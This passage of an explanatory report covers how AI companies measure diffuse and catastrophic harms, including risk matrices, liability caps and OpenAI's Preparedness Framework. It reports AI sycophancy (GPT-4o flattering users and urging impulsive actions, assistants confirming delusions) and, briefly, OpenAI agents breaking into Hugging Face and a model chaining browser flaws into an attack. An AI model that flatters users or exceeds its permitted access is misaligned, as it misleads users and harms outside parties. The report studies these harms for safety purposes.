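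The $2 is also an average, which may conceal larger losses. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic risk assessment deals with seemingly imperceptible effects on many people better than Parfit's approach does. Suppose the assistant's advice does no harm to 999 users in 1,000 and costs the other one $2,000. The average loss is still $2, but 10,000 people a year each lose $2,000. They would notice the loss but probably blame their own judgement.

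### How the usual numbers miss Harm D

An average includes all of Harm D but makes it look trivial. If users spend an average of $20,000 a year on decisions they discuss with the assistant, a $2 loss is 0.01% of that, which is too small to appear on a dashboard that shows one decimal place.

If the company sets a per-user cut-off and investigates only problems that cost a user at least $50, it will investigate Harm C but never Harm D, which is four times as large in total. A cut-off based on the damage from a single incident would also miss Harm D, because there is no incident.

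Companies often decide whether to release a new version by running an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. In a two-week test, Harm D amounts to about 8 cents per user. Suppose that luck makes the results of users' decisions vary widely over those two weeks, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $100. A common rule of thumb gives the number of users each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

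16 × (standard deviation / difference)² = 16 × ($100 / $0.077)² ≈ 27 million.

The company has only 10 million users.

Companies rarely measure the results of users' decisions. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests versions of an AI assistant by their effect on engagement over seven days. To decide which versions to test, the researchers used a model trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours. They warn that this measure doesn't distinguish users who return because the assistant was useful from those who return because it wasn't. Someone who gets bad advice and comes back to ask what went wrong counts as a success. The researchers also say that engagement is not user welfare, and that people should review the model's predictions before acting on them.

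### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A test that measures whether users like a version of a model can favour a harmful one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

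The problem arose in training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

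The company then reviewed the new version in several ways.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

The testers were uneasy about the update but did not explicitly report sycophancy, a risk OpenAI staff had been discussing for some time. OpenAI had to weigh that unease against favourable numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

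The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

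OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its launch process, planned an early trial phase for volunteers, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. Most importantly, it committed to block launches over problems such as deception or personality based on proxy measures or testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good. Under that commitment, it can stop a launch over a harm it cannot measure precisely.

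Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither gives figures for the A/B test. The sycophancy was obvious enough for users to object within days, so the episode is only a partial example of a diffuse harm. A milder version could have passed the same checks and stayed in use for much longer.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

A company can also adopt a metric partly for its users' benefit and still miss the harm. In January 2018, Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to improve well-being by encouraging contact with friends and family, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the company also made the change because users had been commenting and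 posting less, and staff feared they might eventually leave.

The internal point system gave a like one point and a significant comment 30. Ten such comments in an angry argument would earn 300 points, while 100 likes on a holiday photo would earn 100, before adjustments for how well the people knew each other.

By the company's main measures, the change worked. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But many users surveyed that summer said the quality of their feeds had declined. Internal researchers later found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula favoured.

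Some of the harm would be hard to detect in any A/B test of users. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. If a party posts the same attacks to everyone, they reach users in both test groups, so comparing the groups would not show how much angrier politics had become.

In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the formula's emphasis on likely reshares for health and civic information, after tests showed that this limited false content. Staff proposed extending the change to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the team that presented the proposal to Zuckerberg, wrote in an internal memo that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company knew about the harm and had a possible remedy, but would not apply it more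 widely if doing so significantly lowered the metric.

Facebook's spokesman replied that the world's divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change was not their source. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames the formula for political polarisation in general, but it doesn't explain why users thought their own feeds had become worse.

### What sycophantic models do to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a real past conflict with either a sycophantic AI or one that disapproved of their actions. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more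 and were 13% more inclined to use it again. An A/B test based on ratings or return visits would therefore favour the more harmful version.

But this experiment can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism, because it had no neutral AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI for the study. In surveys during those weeks, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

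Nobody could notice a difference of 0.19 points in their own life. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, so a company that monitored only its most vulnerable users would miss most of the harm. But social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the researchers chose topics on which uncritical agreement was likely to do harm. They found no difference in mood or in time spent with other people.

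Harm D concerns decisions, and the evidence on those is more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI before deciding. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial view than against it. Even so, participants who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, whereas they would have ended up further apart if the AI had pushed them further in the direction they already favoured. Accuracy also improved on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite.

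A second, more sycophantic version brought people together less, though it still didn't drive them apart. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. Users may like agreement only up to a point, which would explain why they preferred the sycophantic AI in the study by Cheng and colleagues but objected to ChatGPT's update.

Whether Harm D exists therefore depends on what the assistant is compared with. An assistant could leave each user $10 a year better off than having no assistant, but $2 worse off than a less agreeable version would. With 10 million users, a company that compares its assistant only with having none would record a benefit of $100 million and miss the additional $20 million that users would gain from the less agreeable version.

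### Ways to find the harm

One remedy is a long-run control group. The company could keep a random group of users on the old version for a year while everyone else receives the updates. Over a year, Harm D grows from 8 cents to $2 per user, while good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the standard deviation grows only from $100 to about $510. Each group now needs

16 × ($510 / $2)² ≈ 1 million users,

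which a company with 10 million can manage.

Random assignment matters because people who use chatbots heavily differ from those who don't. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned type of chatbot use had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier. Without random assignment, it would be easy to conclude that the chatbot had made these people lonely.

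The length of a test also affects its result. In a month-long experiment described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a personal relationship with users improved their mood more than one that avoided it. A one-day test would have favoured the relationship-seeking AI, but its advantage shrank with repeated use, and the researchers found no lasting benefit to well-being.

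The main difficulty is learning how users' decisions turned out, which usually means asking them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 37% responded. The study corrected for this statistically, but the results may still look too good if the people a product harms are the least likely to answer. The results of a year-long test also come late. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a test over that period would measure the combined effect of several versions, most of them already replaced.

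Surveys of users' considered preferences are quicker. A month after a conversation, the company could ask users whether they followed the advice and are glad they did, instead of asking for a thumbs-up when the conversation ends. Surveys can correct a flattering official figure, as Thomas and Uminsky (2020) show in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. English hospitals once reported seeing 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients said they had waited less than that. Facebook's surveys also revealed a decline that its engagement figures did not show.

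But users often don't know that an assistant has misled them, whereas patients know how long they waited. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues frequently described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair". Users' considered preferences may also favour sycophancy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they found it the most understanding or the easiest to talk to.

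The company could also look for patterns across its whole user population. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude without exposing users' raw data. In 0.076% of them, the assistant risked severely distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

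This method works best for harms that are visible in a single transcript. Harm D may not be, because one answer that supports a user's plan could be correct. Conlon and Schwardmann's approach is better suited to a diffuse harm. They sent models pairs of opening messages that described the same decision but leaned opposite ways, and checked whether the models' arguments shifted to suit the user. A company could run that test before every launch, without waiting a year. It would still need a control group to find out how much a given slant harms users.

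### Whether users' welfare is the company's business

All these remedies involve a company deciding what is good for its users, who are adults and may prefer an agreeable assistant. If each user values the pleasant conversation at $5 a year and loses $2 a year through worse decisions, each still gains $3, and a company that fixed Harm D would make them worse off. Sharma and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's can disempower the user even when the intent is good.

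The company can't avoid influencing its users, because it has to give the assistant some default personality. If it relies on thumbs-up ratings to choose one, it is still deciding that users' immediate reactions matter more than what they would think later. It could measure the harm without overriding anyone, by telling users that the agreeable version tends to lead to slightly worse decisions and letting them choose. OpenAI planned to offer several default personalities after the April episode. Choice alone may not reduce the harm much, given how many people picked the sycophantic AI after trying the alternatives, but users who know about the harm can at least decide whether to accept it. Someone has to measure it first, because users can't learn about it from their own experience.

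Users also can't consent on behalf of everyone the advice affects. When the sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a relationship, some of the harm fell on a friend, relative or partner who had not chosen the assistant and could not rate it.

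## Catastrophic harms on a likelihood-and-impact scale

Harm E, unlike Harm D, would be obvious if it happened. It is a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage, and the company responsible has $2 billion. A harm too large for the company responsible to pay for is called a catastrophic harm. The disaster has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in any year, so the company must decide how much to spend on prevention without having seen a case. Many companies make such decisions with a risk matrix, a grid that combines a score for likelihood with a score for impact.

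### Outages and a disaster on the same grid

Staff score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, then multiply the two. Companies choose their own levels, but these are fairly typical:

| Likelihood | Impact 1: under $1 million | Impact 2: $1–10 million | Impact 3: $10–100 million | Impact 4: $100 million–$1 billion | Impact 5: over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: more than once a year | 5 | 10 (Harm A) | 15 | 20 | 25 |
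| 4: 50–100% a year | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3: 10–50% a year | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2: 1–10% a year | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1: under 1% a year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (Harm E) |

The outages (Harm A) happen ten times a year and cost $1 million each, so they score 5 × 2 = 10. The disaster scores 1 × 5 = 5. A manager who starts with the highest scores will deal with the outages first, although the disaster has a larger expected loss ($100 million a year, compared with $10 million for the outages).

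Part of the error comes from where the scales stop. The lowest likelihood level groups a 1-in-10,000 chance with chances of nearly 1%, which overstates Harm E's likelihood by up to a factor of 100. The highest impact level groups $1 trillion with $1 billion, which understates its impact by up to a factor of 1,000.

Multiplying the scores adds to the error because they are ordinal, meaning they show only the order of the levels. An impact rated 4 is about 100 times as large as one rated 2, but it only doubles the score. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such scores with actual quantities and probability distributions.

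### When matrices misrank risks

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can reliably compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Very different risks often get the same score. For example, a 0.9% annual chance of losing $1.1 billion scores 5, as Harm E does, but its expected loss of about $10 million a year is a tenth of Harm E's.

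Matrices do worst when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. Suppose a simple matrix has only two levels on each scale, divided at 50% and $50 million:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65% (high) | $10 million (low) | Medium | $6.5 million |
| Second | 10% (low) | $65 million (high) | Medium | $6.5 million |
| Third | 35% (low) | $40 million (low) | Low | $14 million |

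The third risk is more than twice as large as either of the others but gets the lowest rating. A manager who used the matrix to choose between it and one of the others would always be wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's results for project managers, points out that this pattern is quite common. The company's list is an example, since its largest harm is also its rarest.

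Colouring Harm E's cell red would give anything in it urgent attention whatever its score, but it would violate Cox's requirement that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green one. That requirement seems the least a matrix should meet. The bottom row includes chances as small as anyone likes, so Harm E's cell includes a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $2 billion, which is an expected loss of $2 a year. The bottom-left cell, which must be green, includes a 0.9% chance of losing $900,000, or $8,100 a year. A company might reasonably accept a few such false alarms to avoid overlooking a disaster, but it would need another way to tell them from the serious risks.

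A matrix can also hide the benefit of a safeguard. Reducing the chance of the disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would save society an expected $99 million a year, but the score would still be 5. A team that had to show progress on the matrix would do better to reduce the outages from ten a year to fewer than one, which would save about $9 million and lower the outages' score.

These results are about the grids themselves and don't show how much harm matrices do in practice. A matrix can be a good way to start a discussion about a risk, and staff may discuss the risk at length and then ignore its score. But Cox noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

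### A company can lose only what it has

Replacing the scores with dollars would not be enough if the company entered only its own losses. A company with limited liability can go bankrupt, but its owners don't have to pay its remaining debts. This company therefore loses at most $2 billion from a $1 trillion disaster:

- expected loss to society: 1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million a year
- expected loss to the company: 1/10,000 × $2 billion = $0.2 million a year.

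Under the earlier formula for harms to outsiders, the company pays 0.2% of the harm, because no court can collect $1 trillion from a company that has $2 billion. Fraud against strangers (Harm B) also costs the company $0.2 million a year, but better records and lawyers more willing to sue could make it pay for more of that harm.

Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full amount they owe "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects behaviour. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it ignores any loss above $100 million. It may also spend too little on running the plant safely.

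In a simplified version of Shavell's model, society wants to minimise the cost of safeguards plus the expected harm. The company minimises the cost of safeguards plus the expected harm up to the value of its assets. Suppose it has three options for Harm E:

| Spending on safeguards per year | Chance of disaster per year | Spending plus society's expected loss | Spending plus the company's expected loss |
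|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $0.2 million |
| $10 million | 1 in 20,000 | $60 million | $10.1 million |
| $30 million | 1 in 50,000 | $50 million | $30.04 million |

Society would want the company to spend $30 million. On its own figures, the company should spend nothing.

Under strict liability, which applies even to a careful company, this one would need assets of about $667 billion before the $30 million option became its cheapest. Under a negligence rule that required the same safeguards, it would need about $400 billion, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing. Shavell shows the general result that negligence rules produce proper care at a lower level of assets than strict liability does. A company with $2 billion has far too little for either rule to make the $30 million option its cheapest.

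Net assets may understate what the owners could lose. If investors expect large future profits, the company's shares could be worth $100 billion, and a disaster would wipe out that value too. The owners' expected loss would then be $10 million a year, which is enough to justify some cheap safeguards but is still only a tenth of society's expected loss. The cap on the owners' losses can also be lower than the company's net assets. If the company put its riskiest product in a subsidiary with assets of $100 million, and courts respected the separation, the expected loss would fall to $10,000 a year.

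### Character.AI's bankruptcy

No AI company has caused anything like Harm E, but the bankruptcy of the companion service Character.AI illustrates the cap on a small scale. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Other families also sued. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle several of the cases, according to Fortune (2026). They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

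By the company's own account, the injury claims were only a contributing cause of its bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". In a declaration, the chief executive said it had spent $10 million a month on computing power in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that, according to the filings, legal costs contributed but the business was unsustainable even without them.

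The case better shows what is left for anyone with a claim. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. It entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In December the winning bidder offered $24.7 million in cash for the app and the continuing business, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney had separately offered $20 million to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The two deals would bring in about $45 million, less than the debt.

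The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows. A buyer who gets those terms generally doesn't take on the seller's old debts, so people with claims have to seek payment from the sale money. In American bankruptcies, people with injury claims usually rank behind lenders who hold collateral.

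It is unclear how much this matters for Character.AI's users. The parties had settled Garcia's case and the court had dismissed it by October, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. Bot Mutiny found no explanation in the filings it reviewed of what would happen to the remaining lawsuits. Some families also had a claim against Google, which can pay far more than Character.AI, but a victim of Harm E might have no second defendant.

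The fall in value also suggests that $0.2 million overstates what this report's invented company would pay for Harm E. The company's net assets are worth $2 billion while it is operating. After a disaster, customers would leave, and whatever remained would probably sell for much less.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks have long needed to summarise large, unlikely losses in one number. The best-known attempt is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio has a given probability of not exceeding over a given period. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $50 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than $50 million on only one day in 100.

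Value at risk doesn't measure how much the bank could lose on that one day. Suppose a trader sells protection against a borrower's default. The trade earns $20 million in a normal year and loses $2 billion in the one year in 200 when the borrower defaults. Because the default is less likely than 1 in 100, the trade shows no loss at the 99% level. If the trader doubles the trade, the possible loss grows to $4 billion, but the bank still sees only a larger profit.

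Before 2008, banks used value at risk to set limits for traders, and regulators let many large banks use it to calculate how much capital to hold. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Governance for Smarter KPIs* blames the financial crisis partly on the banks' dependence on this metric. They did not adjust it as they took on more risky mortgages and default swaps (contracts much like the one in the example). Value at risk was designed for normal markets and gave the banks little warning, in some cases underestimating their losses by orders of magnitude. Banks had also borrowed heavily, which would have made large losses dangerous under any metric.

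Expected shortfall measures the size of the extreme losses that value at risk leaves out. At the 99% level, it is the average loss across the worst 1% of outcomes. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, chose it to replace value at risk in its rules on trading losses.

For Harm E, take 10,000 possible years. In 9,999 of them nothing happens, so the 99% value at risk is zero. The worst 1% is 100 years, of which one contains the disaster and 99 contain nothing:

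expected shortfall = (1 × $1 trillion + 99 × $0) / 100 = $10 billion.

If the company counts only what it can lose, the same calculation gives $2 billion / 100 = $20 million.

| Measure of Harm E | Society's loss | The company's capped loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $0.2 million |
| Value at risk, 99% | $0 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | $10 billion | $20 million |

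A board that asks how bad a 1-in-100 year could be is asking for value at risk, which is zero for Harm E. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years, does include the disaster, but it depends on the estimated probability. If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, society's expected shortfall is $100 billion, and a bank or company that assumes 1 in 10,000 will underestimate it by a factor of ten. The cap also still applies to expected shortfall, and here it makes the figure 500 times smaller.

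### Taking the cap off the scale

The simplest remedy is to add more impact levels. If each new level is ten times the last, $1 trillion falls in level 8, and Harm E scores 1 × 8 = 8. That is still below the outages' score of 10 because staff are multiplying ordinal scores.

The company could instead score each column by its power of ten and add the two scores. Ten outages a year is 10^1 and $1 million is 10^6, so the outages score 1 + 6 = 7. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is 10^−4 and $1 trillion is 10^12, so the disaster scores −4 + 12 = 8. Adding the exponents multiplies the underlying amounts, so a difference of one point means a tenfold difference in expected loss. The disaster now correctly ranks above the outages, and a safeguard that makes it 100 times less likely lowers its score by two points.

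This costs the company almost nothing, but it works only if staff enter the harm to everyone. A finance team that enters $2 billion will get a score of about 5.3, well below the score for the outages. Staff also have to distinguish a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, which most people can't do by intuition.

### A separate list for ruinous risks

A company could also stop ranking disasters against outages and put any harm that might exceed its assets on a separate list with its own rule. For example, the rule could bar the company from releasing a model unless the total chance of such a harm is below 1 in 100,000 a year. The safeguards needed to meet that limit would be required, as fire exits are, so staff would not have to show that the safeguards save money. NIST similarly advises stopping development when catastrophic risks are present. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark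 of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

The list avoids the need for an exact ranking, since staff only have to show that the risk is below the limit. That is still hard to show, and a manager who wants to release a model has an incentive to accept a low estimate. The limit should also apply to the total risk across all scenarios. If it applied to each scenario separately, a team could divide a 1-in-10,000 risk into 20 scenarios of 1 in 200,000 each and pass every one.

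Someone also has to choose the limit, and the grades for published safety policies showed that few AI developers have stated one as a probability and a severity. If this company chose a limit that suited its owners, it could reintroduce the cap through the list.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could put the whole harm into the company's accounts. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $100 million a year, the same as society's expected loss. If insurers lowered the premium in line with the risk, adopting the $30 million safeguards would reduce the premium to $20 million. The company would spend $30 million to save $80 million, so its managers could approve the safeguards on ordinary business grounds.

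Companies won't buy this cover voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. Shavell explains why with the example of a person who has $30,000 and might owe $100,000. If that person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have to bear. For Harm E, 99.8% of the company's premium would pay for other people's losses.

Even then, compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken it when they can't, as Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. An insurer can check whether an AI company has installed a filter, but will find it much harder to check whether engineers take warnings seriously or test a model thoroughly before a deadline. If the premium is the same either way, a fully insured company gains nothing by being careful. Shavell also warns that such requirements can keep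 out people with few assets, including some whose activities would be worthwhile. A small company with a useful and fairly safe product might be unable to afford the policy.

For Harm E, the larger obstacle is that an insurer can be judgment-proof too. If the largest policy available pays $50 billion, the fair premium is $5 million a year, 25 times the company's expected loss without insurance. But the $10 million safeguards would save only $2.5 million in premiums and the $30 million safeguards only $4 million, so the company would still buy neither.

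Nuclear power is an example of how a government may handle the remainder. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to carry liability insurance, and they now also share the cost of any accident that exceeds one operator's cover. The act also caps their total liability, so the public still bears the risk of the worst accidents. Compulsory insurance therefore works better for harms somewhat larger than a company's assets than for harms hundreds of times larger.

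### Guessed probabilities and tiny ones

A sceptical finance director could object that all these figures rest on a made-up probability. Nobody has data on a disaster that has never happened, and a figure like "1 in 10,000" can make a guess look like a measurement.

The company can't avoid guessing, though. A score of 1 on the matrix is a guess that the chance is below 1%, and leaving the harm out of the register has the same effect on the budget as guessing zero. It can make a better guess by breaking the disaster into steps. Suppose experts think there is a 1-in-10 chance each year that criminals steal the company's model, a 1-in-20 chance that the thieves then try to cause a disaster with it, and a 1-in-50 chance that they succeed:

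1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/10,000.

Tests and past thefts give some evidence about each step, but the errors in the estimates also multiply. If all three estimates are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the true chance could be as high as about 1 in 370 or as low as about 1 in 270,000.

That is a very wide range, but a decision may not need a narrower one. The $10 million safeguards halve the chance of disaster, so they are worth buying for society if

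chance × ½ × $1 trillion > $10 million,

which means a chance above 1 in 50,000. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20,000 can still agree on the safeguards. If some of them think it is 1 in 270,000, the calculation doesn't settle the matter, and the company would do better to pay for tests of the step they disagree about most.

The finance director's stronger worry is that extremely unlikely harms can outweigh all others. Suppose an employee imagines a one-in-a-billion chance of a harm worth a billion billion dollars. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, ten times Harm E's, so a company that budgets by expected loss alone would give this harm priority. The employee could raise the figure further by imagining something worse. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his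 wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

Harm E is far from that. An American's chance of dying in a road accident in a given year is also around 1 in 10,000, and people sensibly wear seat belts. The company can also ask anyone who raises a possible disaster to describe the steps that would lead to it, the evidence for each, and how much a particular safeguard would reduce the chance. The employee with the billion-billion-dollar harm would struggle to answer. These questions aren't a formula for separating serious risks from fantasies, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

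Some companies may prefer a cut-off, ignoring any chance below, say, 1 in 5,000 a year. That would remove the fantasies and Harm E together. It may look harmless to one company, but suppose 100 companies each run an independent 1-in-10,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster and all use the same cut-off. The chance that at least one disaster happens within ten years is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%,

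and none of the 100 risk registers would mention it.

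## Which harms enter AI developers' safety frameworks

An AI developer that leaves the disaster (Harm E) out of its risk register may still test for it under its safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model becomes dangerous. The developer asks what its model could help someone do, regardless of what the harm would cost the company. It sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and tests whether new models have reached it.

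Harms that no key performance indicator (KPI) measures, such as a pandemic, can therefore get staff and money, because nobody has to show that they would affect business performance. But developers still have to choose which abilities to test, and they can set a threshold much more easily for a danger they can measure.

### From a threat to a delayed release

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, which could produce new dangers faster than people can oversee them.

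For biological weapons, OpenAI staff start with a threat model, an account of how the harm could come about. In it, a person with only basic technical training makes a known biological weapon with help that the tools of 2021 could not have given. A model that can provide that help meets the threshold OpenAI calls High. Automated tests check, for example, how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies. If a model meets the High threshold, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that meets a second threshold, Critical, also needs safeguards during development. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to follow the committee's recommendations, and the board can reverse that decision.

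Crossing a threshold can delay a model and require more computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be the first to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later confirmed the rating. It reports that when experts had Astra attack a well-protected web browser, the model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It also expanded its monitoring, which by its estimate uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

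The framework was only part of why OpenAI slowed down. OpenAI gave a second reason, which was that its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm's systems has commercial reasons to improve its security, with or without a capability threshold.

### Five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria in the first column below. The second column paraphrases OpenAI's definitions, and the other three apply them to different harms. The entries in those three columns are judgements, not OpenAI's own scores.

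| Criterion | What it requires | Help with bioweapons | Mass persuasion | Slow loss of human skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the AI to severe harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests of the model that closely track the potential for harm | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Severe | A plausible route to harm on the scale OpenAI defines | Yes | Disputed | Possibly, over many years |
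| Net new | Nobody could do this at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Yes, for novices | Probably | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | Yes | Disputed | Hard to show in advance |

Bioweapons fit the criteria easily. Mass persuasion can also count as "net new", even though propaganda is ancient, because the definition covers outcomes that nobody could previously achieve for the same cost. OpenAI pointed out in the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), that strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort and that a model could make it almost free.

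Loss of skill is harder to fit in. Suppose doctors make 100 million decisions a year without AI help, because the system is down or they disagree with it. After years of relying on AI, they make a fatal mistake in 30 of every million such decisions, up from 10. The extra deaths come to

100 million × 20/1,000,000 = 2,000 a year,

so the total passes OpenAI's "thousands" within a few years. But no test of the model would reveal this. The same model could wear away doctors' skills in a hospital that uses it for every diagnosis, and preserve them in one that makes doctors commit to an answer first. Early on, hospitals could still retrain their staff, so the harm would look remediable. It would stop being so once the doctors who could teach the skill had retired.

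A risk must meet all five criteria, however large it is. Suppose an AI system is almost certain to cause $50 billion of damage a year for ten years, but the company could stop the damage at any time by changing the system. That risk would fail the fifth criterion. Harm E could meet all five, although its expected loss is only $100 million a year.

There is a reasonable case for this, because preparing in advance is most useful for harms that people can't deal with once they have started. The blogger Mowshowitz, who attacked the criteria in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that a harm people can fix later is a good candidate for leaving out. But somebody has to notice a harm before fixing it. The slightly worse decisions in Harm D are reversible in principle, since the company could release a less agreeable version tomorrow, but it has no reason to do so while nobody knows that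 users are losing money.

### What OpenAI moved and removed

OpenAI introduced the five criteria in April 2025 and used them to revise its list of dangers. Three items lost the status they had in 2023.

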